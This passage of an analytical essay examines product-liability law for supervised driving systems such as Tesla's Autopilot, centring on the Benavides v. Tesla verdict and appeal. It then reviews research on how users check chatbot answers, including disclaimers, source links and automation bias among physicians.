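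Wilkinson's distinction is useful for supervision warnings. A driver who hangs a weight on the steering wheel to fool the torque sensor is much like Hood. A driver who watches the road but is thinking about work is closer to the man who slipped on the garbage truck. Reading a phone is somewhere in between. It is a reckless choice, but it takes much less determination than dismantling a saw, and carmakers know it is common. I expect courts to disagree about it.

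If the maker is liable, the user's fault can still reduce the award. Robertson notes that carmakers place full responsibility for crashes on the person supervising the system, and argues that this is probably wrong under current law. She thinks the maker is more likely to bear primary liability when a driver's misplaced trust leads to a crash, perhaps with a reduction for the driver's comparative fault. Even a very clear warning doesn't settle whether the award is reduced. Goodrich argued that failing to heed a visible warning is conclusive proof of negligence, but the Texas court upheld the jury's finding that Martinez had not been negligent at all. He and a colleague had testified that everyone in their shop inflated tyres that way, and that the tyre-changing machine didn't work.

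### People who never saw the manual

Most of these defences depend on something the injured person knew, read or did, so they are much weaker against a pedestrian. A pedestrian has not read the manual, accepted any terms or chosen to look at a phone instead of the road, and can't take over the steering.

Suppose a jury puts the damages from a crash at $10 million and assigns 60% of the fault to the driver and 40% to the carmaker. If the driver was injured, the carmaker owes the driver $4 million, or nothing in the many states that bar recovery by a plaintiff who bears most of the fault. If a blameless pedestrian was injured, the carmaker owes $4 million and the driver owes the other $6 million, though in some states the carmaker must also pay the driver's share if the driver can't.

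FindLaw's *New Warnings About Product Liability* describes a similar case from Washington, D.C. A driver reversed a milling machine over a co-worker's foot and leg after the alarm failed to sound. The manufacturer had told workers, in the manual and on a sign on the machine, to stay ten feet away, and had told operators to check the alarm. An appeals court still upheld a $16.7 million award because warnings do not "immunize" a manufacturer from liability for a defective design. The co-worker could at least have read the sign, whereas a pedestrian usually can't tell that an approaching car is steering itself.

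A supervision warning gives the carmaker much less protection against claims by bystanders than against claims by the person who received it, but bystanders don't always win. They still have to prove a defect, and the carmaker can argue that the driver's inattention was the only real cause. They can also be partly at fault themselves, as the NTSB thought Elaine Herzberg was in the Tempe crash.

### The argument over warnings

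The drafters of the Third Restatement cited the law professor Howard Latin, whose 1994 article "Good Warnings, Bad Products, and Cognitive Limitations" drew on research about how people think. He concluded that warnings should supplement a reasonably safe design and never replace one. Others drew different lessons from that research, and Hanson and Kysar (1999) put Latin and the economist W. Kip Viscusi in opposing camps.

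Supervision warnings support Latin's argument especially well. Comment l covers people who don't receive a warning, don't pay attention to it or don't care enough to follow it. Mackworth's volunteers fit none of these descriptions, and their performance still declined. A mechanic who remembers the label on a tyre can comply fully by stepping back, but a driver who remembers the manual can still fail to supervise the system as instructed.

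Defenders of manufacturers reply that makers are not insurers. Makers know more about their products, but customers control how they use them. Hecht added that careful users pay higher prices when careless ones win damages. Ausness (2014), in *Danger Is My Business*, gives weight to personal autonomy and to consumers' interest in being able to buy cheaper but less safe products.

These are good reasons not to make carmakers pay for every crash, but weaker reasons to let a warning replace a cheap safeguard. If careful supervisors also miss failures, careful buyers may need the protection that higher prices pay for, so those prices don't only subsidise the careless. And customers' freedom to choose a cheaper, riskier car doesn't entitle them to accept the risk on behalf of pedestrians.

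The argument that users are often best placed to prevent harm deserves more sympathy. Lawyers and economists often want liability to fall on the "least-cost avoider", the party who can prevent the harm with the least expense or effort. A driver can put down a phone at no expense, while a camera to monitor the driver costs money. But a driver can't easily stay focused in the second hour of an uneventful journey, and a carmaker can help with an alert or a limit on use. Robertson applies the same principle and concludes that carmakers should bear a share of the responsibility. I think that share should depend on which of these failures caused the crash.

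Some lawyers also worry that liability for inadequate warnings encourages makers to write too many. Wilkinson refused to require Ryobi to explain that the blade might detach, because adding a line for every possible accident would make labels too long to read. He cited James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, the law professors who went on to draft the Third Restatement. Moore and Lewis (2021), in *Remove Child Before Washing*, observe that readers who see many obvious warnings pay less attention to the rest. This is a sound objection to longer manuals, but it also supports Latin's case for safer designs. If each new warning weakens the others, makers have more reason to remove a danger or guard against it, and to save warnings for whatever is left.

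### States that go their own way

Not all states have followed the Third Restatement. These are the main groups in Clune's survey, though several states have their own rules and fall outside them.

| Rule for design claims | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| Consumer expectations | Idaho, Kansas, Nebraska, Nevada, Oklahoma, Rhode Island, Vermont |
| Consumer expectations, with risk-utility evidence where ordinary experience isn't enough | Connecticut, Oregon |
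| Either test, at the plaintiff's choice | Alaska, Hawaii, Pennsylvania, Tennessee, Washington |
| Either test in simple cases, risk-utility in complex ones | Arizona, California, Colorado |
| Risk-utility, with proof of a reasonable alternative design | In the South, Alabama, Georgia, Kentucky, Louisiana, Mississippi, South Carolina, Texas and West Virginia; in the Midwest, Iowa, Michigan, Minnesota, Ohio and Wisconsin; in New England, Maine and Massachusetts; also the District of Columbia |

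Clune adds Florida to the states that divide cases by complexity, but relies on a decision by an intermediate appeals court, which cannot overrule the state supreme court's 2015 rejection of the risk-utility test.

A state can follow the Third Restatement's test for a defect but depart from it on warnings, as South Carolina may do. Its legislature enacted section 402A in the 1970s and adopted the comments, including comment j, as a statement of its intent. Justia's *Hickerson v. Yamaha Motor Corporation, U.S.A* (2018) summarises a federal appeal by a woman injured internally in a personal watercraft accident. She had not read the warnings or worn the protective clothing they recommended. The court predicted that South Carolina's highest court would follow comment j, and ruled that Yamaha's adequate warnings also defeated her design claim. Moore and Lewis point out that the judges did not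 mention that the state's highest court had adopted the risk-utility test in 2010, despite the same statute.

In July 2026 the same federal court asked the South Carolina Supreme Court whether adequate warnings bar a design claim. The case, *Near v. Enerco Group, Inc* (published on FindLaw), concerns Doug Belger, who was warming himself beside his nephew's propane heater when his clothes caught fire. He later died. Enerco, the manufacturer, had warned in the manual that clothing should never come within thirty inches of the heater's face. Belger had not received the manual, and the only warning he could have seen was the word "HOT" stamped on the reflector. People buy such a heater to stand near it, much as they buy driver assistance to relax a little at the wheel. If the South Carolina court answers yes, a maker of either product could defeat a design claim there with an adequate warning,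 even if a better guard or a $50 camera would have prevented the injury.

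## Benavides v. Tesla and the defence that the driver must supervise

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, Tesla argued to a federal jury in Miami in 2025 that the driver was responsible. The facts suited that argument well, because the driver admitted that he hadn't been watching the road and that watching it was his job. The jury still found Tesla partly responsible, and Tesla has appealed.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

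George McGee bought a Model S early in 2019. Two or three times a week he drove about 100 miles between Boca Raton and the Florida Keys, and he hoped Autopilot would make the trip easier. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes one of those drives, on the night of April 25, 2019, and the two sides agreed on most of what happened.

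McGee was driving near Key Largo on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road with no central divider and little lighting. Autopilot's cruise control would not exceed 45 mph there, so he pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. The dashboard displayed a warning that the cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator. He crashed 66 seconds later, and the car kept steering itself for nearly all of that time.

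Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* adds that McGee was on the phone to American Airlines, trying to book a flight, when he dropped the phone and reached down for it. The road ahead ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. Autopilot switched itself off about 1.65 seconds before impact and showed a visual alert while McGee was looking at the floor. The car hit the Tahoe and pushed it into two people on a date. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was severely injured.

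McGee told the emergency operator, "Oh my God, I wasn't looking." He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds at the speed he was driving. An attentive driver would have had that long to react in only about a sixth of the Autopilot crashes that NHTSA could time.

Tesla's own data showed that McGee was a poor supervisor. After three warnings about inattention, Autopilot locked a driver out for the rest of the drive, which Tesla called a strikeout. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, many of them less than ten minutes apart. He had learned to end a strikeout by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and switching Autopilot on again, which he did on average two and a half minutes after losing it. On the night of the crash he had already had one strikeout, and one more chime would have triggered another. Tesla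 recorded all this but did not retrain him or significantly restrict his use of the system.

### Two accounts of the cause

Before the trial, Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom for summary judgment, which a court grants when no reasonable jury could find for the other side. Tesla argued that McGee was the only real cause because he had chosen to speed and to reach for the phone, and had missed a stop sign and a red light that he could have seen by looking up.

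The plaintiffs' own experts made several concessions that helped Tesla. Alan Moore, an engineer who reconstructs crashes, agreed that McGee could have been distracted by his phone and hit the Tahoe in a car without Autopilot, and that drivers without Autopilot also run that stop sign. He also accepted that in the last five seconds McGee was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash. Mary Cummings, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems, said it would be speculative to claim that McGee would have left his phone alone without Autopilot. She knew of no study showing that Tesla drivers on Autopilot reach for dropped objects more often than other drivers.

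Benavides's estate and Angulo accepted that McGee had been careless, but argued that this was a predictable result of a system that made drivers complacent and did little about it. McGee had testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and expected it to stop for a parked car.

Under Florida law, the plaintiffs had to show that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in the harm, but not that it was the only cause or even the main one. The experts' concessions therefore hurt the plaintiffs' case less than they seem to. McGee might have crashed in an ordinary car too, but he would have been steering it. A driver who bends down to the floor while steering by hand soon starts to leave the lane, which gives him a strong reason to sit up. Autopilot removed that reason for as long as the road stayed simple. Bloom accepted a similar argument from Moore.

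Moore also argued that a one-week suspension after each strikeout would have prevented the crash, because McGee had struck out earlier in the drive and would have been driving by hand. Tesla replied that the earlier strikeouts would have fallen at different times under that rule, so nobody could know whether he would have been suspended that night. Bloom called this persuasive but left the question to the jury. She noted that McGee would either have behaved better to keep Autopilot or have kept losing it, and that both would have made the crash less likely. Moore's evidence that suspensions change behaviour was weak, since his "empirical study" consisted of undocumented conversations with Tesla owners. But Tesla had since adopted a similar suspension itself, which made it harder for the company to call the idea baseless.

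### The ruling on warnings

Tesla also asked Bloom to reject the claim that it had failed to warn McGee. It relied on the rule that manufacturers needn't warn about obvious or known dangers, and said that every licensed driver knows the danger of not watching the road.

Bloom thought the relevant danger was instead *relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision*, and found that reasonable people could disagree about whether that danger was obvious. The name suggested a capable machine. Elon Musk had said that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers, and two days before the crash he had predicted that human intervention would soon "decrease safety". In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. There was no evidence that McGee had heard Musk's remarks, but this didn't matter, because obviousness depends on what an ordinary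 consumer would think.

McGee had testified that the car wasn't self-driving and that he was responsible for it at all times. Bloom replied that a ship's captain is also responsible for the voyage, but may still believe that the first mate can handle the ship. A jury could conclude that McGee knew his duty but misunderstood what the car would do if he neglected it.

This is the most useful part of the ruling for other supervised systems. The warning "You are responsible" assigns blame but leaves out how often the machine fails and at what, which users need to know to decide how closely to watch it.

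Bloom found that Tesla might have had a duty to warn, then considered the messages on the car's screen. Before using Autosteer, McGee had to accept that he should enable it only if he was willing to pay close attention. Each time he switched it on, the car displayed a message to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. Florida courts expect a warning to mention the serious harm that may follow if the user ignores it. These messages named no consequence, so Bloom classed them as instructions, which don't fulfil a duty to warn.

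That distinction is rather formal. Most people know what can happen in a car crash, and the words "serious injury or death" would probably not have changed the habits of a man who had carried on through 23 lockouts. A carmaker could satisfy the rule by adding those words to the screen, but its drivers might be no safer.

The owner's manual mentioned injury and death many times. It said Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, and that the cruise control could not detect all objects and might fail to brake, especially above 50 mph. Bloom wrote that these warnings appeared "accurate, clear, and unambiguous", though she did not finally decide the point. McGee had never looked at them, which in Florida usually defeats a claim about a manual's wording.

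An exception applies if the maker's own choices kept the user from reading the warning. Tesla supplied the manual on the car's touchscreen. Cummings said it was hard to access and that McGee, who knew there was a manual, didn't know he could open it there. Bloom left the jury to decide whether this was why he hadn't read it, so the claim survived.

The argument that the manual was too hard to access was the weakest step in the plaintiffs' case. A manual on a screen beside the steering wheel is arguably easier to reach than a book in the glovebox, which many people never open. McGee also testified that he would probably have expected the car to stop even if he had read the warnings. If so, a more accessible manual wouldn't have prevented the crash. But his testimony supports the design claim, because it suggests that written warnings were unlikely to change what he had come to expect after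 three months of driving the car.

### Three safeguards the car lacked

The plaintiffs' main theories concerned the design. They argued first that Tesla let people use Autopilot outside its operational design domain. Card Sound Road had cross traffic, sharp curves and pedestrians, and Tesla told drivers in the manual not to use Autosteer on such roads. The car could identify the type of road from its location, and already used that information to limit its speed. Tesla could therefore have "geofenced" Autopilot, meaning programmed it not to run on roads outside that domain. General Motors already did this with Super Cruise.

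Tesla answered that industry guidance for Level 2 systems left it to the driver to decide when to use them. It added that Super Cruise needed stricter limits because it let drivers take their hands off the wheel. The point about Super Cruise is reasonable, but the argument from industry guidance is harder to accept because Tesla didn't leave the decision entirely to drivers. It blocked Autosteer when a door was open, the driver's seatbelt was undone or the headlights were off, and at speeds above 90 mph.

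The second theory was that Tesla monitored attention badly. The system relied on the force of the driver's hands on the wheel, and its lockout was easy to reset. Tesla argued in its defence that the car had detected McGee's hands during the 20 seconds before the crash, so a faster alert about missing hands would have made no difference. The plaintiffs saw this as a good demonstration of the defect, because the sensor had registered his hands while he was feeling around on the floor.

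The third was that the car had detected the obstacles and neither braked nor sounded an alarm. Tesla said its braking and warning systems were meant for vehicles ahead in the same lane, and that no car sold in 2019 could have coped with the side of a dark, parked SUV at that speed. To support this, its expert tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo. Bloom let the jury hear about the night-time tests but excluded daylight tests at 25 mph as too unlike the crash.

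An alarm alone might not have been enough. Cummings noted that the car had detected the stop sign 61 metres ahead, and Tesla's experts' reconstruction put the Tahoe about 42 metres beyond the sign. At 62 mph the car would cover those 103 metres in under four seconds. If an alarm had sounded when the car detected the sign and McGee had braked hard within a second and a half, he could have stopped in time on a dry road. If he had taken three seconds, the average response time to a routine alert in the IIHS experiment, he would have hit the Tahoe at nearly 50 mph. Automatic braking from the same point would have stopped the car well short of the Tahoe, but Tesla said nobody had that capability.

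Under Florida's consumer-expectations test, the plaintiffs didn't have to prove that a better design existed. Bloom let the design claim go to trial because a crash can have several substantial causes, and McGee's admission established only that he was one of them. She dismissed the manufacturing claim because there was no evidence that this car had been built wrongly. She also dismissed the claim over Tesla's misleading statements because the victims had never relied on any, and reliance is harder for a bystander to prove than for a customer.

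### The verdict and what it can establish

On August 1, 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others, against Tesla alone. According to Insurance Journal, Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. At 33%, those shares imply full amounts of about $59 million and $70 million.

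| | Full compensation | McGee's 67% | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides's estate | $59.1 million | $39.6 million | $19.5 million |
| Dillon Angulo | $70.0 million | $46.9 million | $23.1 million |
| Total | $129.1 million | $86.5 million | $42.6 million |

McGee wasn't a defendant, because he had already settled with the plaintiffs for an undisclosed sum. Tesla's bill came to $242.6 million.

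The argument that the driver must supervise therefore partly succeeded. It helped Tesla avoid about two-thirds of the compensation, although some of that reduction would have come anyway, since a driver who runs a stop sign is at fault in any car. The argument would have helped Tesla far more if McGee had been the one hurt. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that a driver with 67% of the fault would have collected nothing in most states, and that drivers are the victims in most fatal Autopilot crashes.

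The verdict shows that a jury can hear clear warnings and a driver's full confession and still find the maker liable. It doesn't bind any other court, and the facts were unusual, since the driver had 23 recorded lockouts and Tesla's chief executive had spoken so freely about the product. We can't tell from the percentages of fault how much weight the jurors gave to the missing geofence, the weak monitoring or the marketing. The car dated from 2019, and a jury could reasonably decide differently about a newer one with a camera to monitor the driver and longer suspensions of Autopilot. One crash also can't show whether Autopilot causes more crashes than it prevents.

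### The appeal

Tesla asked Bloom to set the verdict aside. She refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of those three states filed a brief supporting Tesla on July 9, as did several business groups. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

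The fullest defence of Tesla among these briefs is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other trade groups joined. The Chamber argues that a reckless person's misuse doesn't make a reasonably safe product unsafe, and that nobody in 2019 expected a car to monitor its driver with a camera or to brake for objects off the road. It also argues that more automatic braking would have increased the risk of being hit from behind, because cars sometimes brake for imaginary hazards. It says there would have been no case against Tesla if the company had sold the car without driver assistance. The Chamber concludes that the verdict penalises a company for adding one safety feature without adding all the others, and that makers will respond by adding none.

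That last argument is a serious one, because if Autopilot prevents more crashes than it causes, a legal rule that discourages it will lead to more deaths, and courts won't hear from the people it would have saved. But the argument leaves out any effect on the driver. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot let him look away for longer, and a maker can reasonably be asked to deal with a risk that its own feature creates.

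The claim that no 2019 car would have prevented the crash is a good answer to the theory about braking but a poor one to the theory about geofencing, since Tesla could have switched Autopilot off on that road with its existing technology. The Chamber also overstates its case when it writes that McGee "overrode every safety feature". He had overridden the cruise control's speed limit, but the parties agreed that Autopilot was still engaged to some degree. They disputed whether pressing the accelerator had also disabled emergency braking.

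### How much punishment the law allows

Tesla's supporters have a stronger case against the $200 million in punitive damages. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a law firm that campaigns for free enterprise, argues that punitive damages are inappropriate where a maker followed industry standards, took steps to reduce misuse and was less to blame than somebody else. It also argues that the constitution bars punitive damages in this case from exceeding compensatory damages. The three states ask for a limit of three times compensatory damages if the court won't throw out the punitive award altogether.

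| Result on appeal | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|
| The judgment stands | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Three to one | $127.8 million | $170.4 million |
| One to one | $42.6 million | $85.2 million |
| No punitive damages | $0 | $42.6 million |
| Tesla wins outright | $0 | $0 |

These figures use Tesla's own share of the compensation as the base, which seems to be what the states mean by "net" damages. The existing punitive award is only about 1.5 times the full $129.1 million in compensation, so it would already be under the states' limit if that were the base.

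Tesla's best authority is a Florida decision from the same year. Jeremy Banner was driving a Model 3 on US 441 when a truck turned across the road in front of him. About ten seconds earlier he had switched on Autosteer and set the cruise control to 69 mph, 14 mph over the speed limit. The car detected no steering, braking or acceleration from him in the last eight seconds. It went under the trailer and he died instantly. His estate sued Tesla, and a trial judge allowed it to seek punitive damages.

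A state appeals court reversed that decision in February 2025. In *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner*, Judge Kuntz (2025) wrote that Florida reserves punitive damages for conduct as bad as criminal manslaughter. He found that Autopilot was "state-of-the-art" and met industry standards, and that Tesla had "repeatedly warned against misuse". Banner was killed in a collision with cross-traffic. He had seen on-screen messages much like the ones McGee saw, which included a statement that Autosteer was designed for highways with no cross-traffic.

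Warnings helped Tesla more in *Banner* than in *Benavides* because the courts were deciding different questions. A jury deciding whether a car is defective considers how dangerous it is in use, and a warning that people don't follow leaves it about as dangerous as before. A court considering punishment asks whether the company was recklessly indifferent to human life. Repeated warnings are some evidence that it wasn't, even if nobody read them, but they become much weaker evidence once the company knows they aren't working.

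Bloom relied on that kind of knowledge when she allowed the plaintiffs to seek punitive damages. After an earlier fatal crash, the NTSB had recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict systems like Autopilot to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla didn't reply, and it left Autopilot available on roads like the one McGee was driving on, although it could have blocked the system there. Bloom distinguished *Banner* because that ruling was about whether the estate could add a claim and was made on a thinner record.

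Bloom's distinction is arguable, but the cases are closer than she suggested. Banner's estate had also pointed to government warnings and eight similar crashes. The Eleventh Circuit has to apply Florida law and may well give the state court's view more weight than Bloom did, so the punitive award looks like the most vulnerable part of the judgment. Tesla's conduct in the lawsuit may not help it. Electrek reports that the trial judge sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. Tesla had denied that certain crash data existed, but an independent researcher later recovered them.

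Florida's legislature could change the rules for later cases. A bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can file it again.

### Tesla's other cases

Tesla has successfully blamed the driver before. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking, and the jury found that Tesla bore no responsibility. That verdict is compatible with *Benavides*, because a drunk driver is easy to blame and the plaintiffs in the earlier trial were on the driver's side.

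Many other cases never reach a jury. Tesla settled just before trial with the family of a man named Huang, who was playing a game on his phone when his car hit a concrete barrier. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) describes another settlement, reached in September 2026. Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, 31, died and his brother was seriously injured when his Model S hit a parked fire truck at about 70 mph on a California motorway in February 2023. Tesla argued that he had ignored warnings in the manual and in the car. Judge Vince Chhabria nevertheless found the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading" and allowed the case to go to trial, where a jury would have heard Musk's claims that the system was "probably better" than a human driver.

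The settlement terms are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how strong Tesla thought its defence was. A large payment would suggest that Tesla feared another verdict like the one in Miami, while a small one might suggest that the family feared a jury would blame the driver. Because Tesla and the plaintiffs choose which cases to settle, the few that go to trial are also a poor guide to how juries would treat the rest.

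### The house in Katy

The Texas crash in which a Model 3 hit a house shows why these disputes depend so heavily on the car's data. According to McClenagan's *Preliminary NTSB findings* (2026), it happened in Katy, near Houston, on June 19, 2026. Marta Avila, who was standing in the front room, died. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on.

ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026) reports the NTSB's preliminary finding in July that the Texas driver had floored the accelerator and so overridden the software. This gave Tesla a much better defence than any warning could. The car was doing more than 70 mph on a residential street. McGee had also pressed the accelerator, but by less than 20%, and his car went on steering itself. The Texas driver may have believed that the software was in control, and without the data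 his account might have been hard to disprove.

Condon (2026) reports in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* that NHTSA is still investigating the crash separately. This is one of 46 special investigations the agency has opened into Tesla's driver-assistance systems in the past decade. Avila's family had already sued both Tesla and the driver, according to ABC13 Houston's *Tesla driver manually overrode FSD, reached speeds of more than 70 mph* (2026).

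If the NTSB's finding holds, the family will struggle to argue that the software drove into the house or that the driver was lulled into not watching it. They could still ask why the car would accelerate at full throttle towards a building. Tesla's manual for McGee's 2019 Model S described a feature that reduces acceleration when the car detects an object directly ahead, but warned drivers not to depend on it.

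## Whether users can check chatbot answers and approve agents' actions

A person reading a chatbot's answer can take hours to check it, whereas George McGee had about 11 seconds in which he could have looked up and seen the end of the road. The vigilance decrement therefore matters much less for the reader than it does on a long drive.

Text is harder to check in other ways. A chatbot's false sentences read as smoothly as its true ones. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that readers take statements without hedges as confident assertions. People also tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know, so they often can't recognise a wrong answer.

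### When a check is worth its cost

Checking can take as much work as doing the task. To be sure that a summary of a contract leaves out nothing important, a person has to read the contract, which is the work they hoped to avoid. Checking can also be expensive when AI agents do it. *VEX-Bench* (2026) measured what agents spend on fact-checking AI-written misinformation. Two cheap models produced articles for about 0.1 cents each, and the agents spent more than 20 cents to check one.

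A check pays if

*k* < *p* × *s* × *L*,

where *k* is the cost of the check, *p* the chance that the answer is wrong, *s* the share of errors that the check would catch, and *L* the loss that the user avoids by catching one. This is Learned Hand's formula for negligence with the user in the manufacturer's place. The figures below are made up and value the user's time at $20 an hour.

| | A substitute for buttermilk in a cake | Whether two medicines are safe together |
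|---|---|---|
| Chance of error (*p*) | 5% | 2% |
| Share of errors caught (*s*) | 80% | 80% |
| Loss avoided (*L*) | $6 | $20,000 |
| Expected benefit of checking | $0.24 | $320 |
| Cost of checking (*k*) | $1 (three minutes online) | $5 (15 minutes with a pharmacist) |

A cook asking a chatbot about a cake and a person asking about medicines see the same notice to "double-check" the answer. The cook is right to ignore it, but the person asking about medicines would be foolish to do so. Someone who obeyed the notice every time would waste a lot of effort checking answers about cakes, and might then stop checking altogether.

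The benefit also depends on how the user checks. Rereading the chatbot's answer about the medicines takes almost no effort, but a user who knows no pharmacology will catch almost no errors that way. A good check often takes a lot of effort, and according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, users are more likely to defer to an AI system as its output gets harder to verify.

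The formula leaves out false alarms, in which a check leads someone to reject a correct answer. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested AI tools for verifying citations and found that false alarms limit the tools' usefulness where errors are rare. It concluded that checks by language models are useful mainly where errors are common, or where a person reviews what they flag.

### Disclaimers, links and forced checks

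In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people attempted logic questions from the US law-school admission test and estimated quantities in images. They first answered alone, then saw a language model's advice and answered again. The experimenters compared three ways of presenting that advice: with a disclaimer, with the uncertain parts highlighted, or with the answer left implicit.

These measures made people rely less on wrong advice but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, which means following good advice as well as rejecting bad advice. A person can avoid some bad advice by distrusting all advice. In signal detection terms, the measures seem to have shifted people's criterion more than they improved their sensitivity.

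Moving the disclaimer may not help much. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, asked 52 people to rate short passages with a disclaimer at the top, at the end, at the end in bold, or nowhere. Placement did not significantly change how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. This is weak evidence, because even people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.26 for a banner at the top. Some participants also took the warning as a sign of honesty, which would be a serious problem if larger experiments confirmed it.

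Source links have worked better. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults difficult yes-or-no questions, along with answers from a fictional AI system. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was wrong | Agreed when it was right |
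|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 67.2% |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% |
| Links | 68.2% | 73.4% |
| Explanation and links | 76.9% | 79.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta, whether or not it was right. Links without explanations helped people accept more correct answers and reject more wrong ones, although people clicked on them only about a quarter of the time. Links also made people take longer to answer. At these rates, if one answer in ten were wrong, links would add about 22 minutes per hundred questions, and people would reject one more wrong answer and accept about six more correct ones. The improvement is worth the extra time for all but the most trivial questions.

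Chatbots usually explain their answers, and Kim and colleagues found that people given an explanation accepted 76.9% of wrong answers even when they also had links. The rate would probably be lower for everyday questions, because the researchers chose questions that most people got wrong unaided.

People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, which made the error visible in the text. Three of the 12 wrong explanations did this. One example was the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

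More specific warnings don't always lead to better checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions, each with an AI answer, links and a search panel. Four of the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers, while the others also saw the model's uncertainty about the whole answer, each step of its reasoning or individual words.

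All four groups got between 62% and 66% of the questions right, and the differences were not significant. Marking uncertain words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Scoring each step of the reasoning cut the estimated rate of clicking on links from 56% to 32%, so people seem to have relied on the scores instead of checking. The scores were a poor substitute because language models are often confident when they are wrong. Checking didn't always work either. One participant who reported careful web searches and great confidence in the results got half of the questions right, the same as guessing would achieve.

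Designers can also force people to think before they accept an answer, for instance by making them say why it might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which this approach significantly reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations. Users often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome, so a company that competes for users has a reason to prefer a small-print warning.

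### The decline of the medical disclaimer

Chatbots used to include more warnings in their answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or that its answer could not replace medical advice.

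| Year of release | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The 2022 figure comes from a single model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the company's later models show the same decline. GPT-4 gave disclaimers in 16.5% of its answers and GPT-4.5 in none.

Sharma and colleagues also report that the share of chatbot answers about medical images that included a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 1.05% figure is hard to reconcile with their other results. One of the four 2025 models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave disclaimers for 69% of chest X-rays and about 26% of mammograms and skin images, so a simple average of the four models would be about 10%.

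The disclaimers that were later lost had not always appeared where they were most useful. GPT-3.5 Turbo put one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions, where a call to a pharmacist can prevent serious harm. Models did somewhat better with images, adding disclaimers more often in high-risk cases, which gives the reader some information about the danger.

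The researchers did not count advice to see a doctor, which may be more useful than a statement that the chatbot isn't one. They also used the companies' programming interfaces, so they would have missed any notice that a chatbot's website displays outside the answer. Companies have kept those notices, and in 2026 Villavicencio and colleagues still called warnings that the models make mistakes "ubiquitous" on the major platforms. These general notices have therefore outlasted warnings that at least concerned the subject of the question.

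Sharma and colleagues want every medical answer to include a disclaimer adapted to the seriousness of the case. Adapting it seems promising, but putting one in every answer would produce another general notice. They did not test whether disclaimers change what patients do, and the experiments above give little reason to expect much from a standard sentence. More accurate models also gave fewer disclaimers about images. That makes some sense because a check is less valuable when errors are less likely, but a missed cancer does as much harm as before.

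### When doctors get wrong advice

Doctors should be better than most users at catching medical errors. In the 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, but for half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

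Physicians who received the altered recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, it averaged about 28 points per altered case. Every physician had access to AI advice, so the trial can't show whether wrong advice is worse than none. But the physicians had 20 hours of training, far more than any notice provides, and the altered recommendations still had a large effect.

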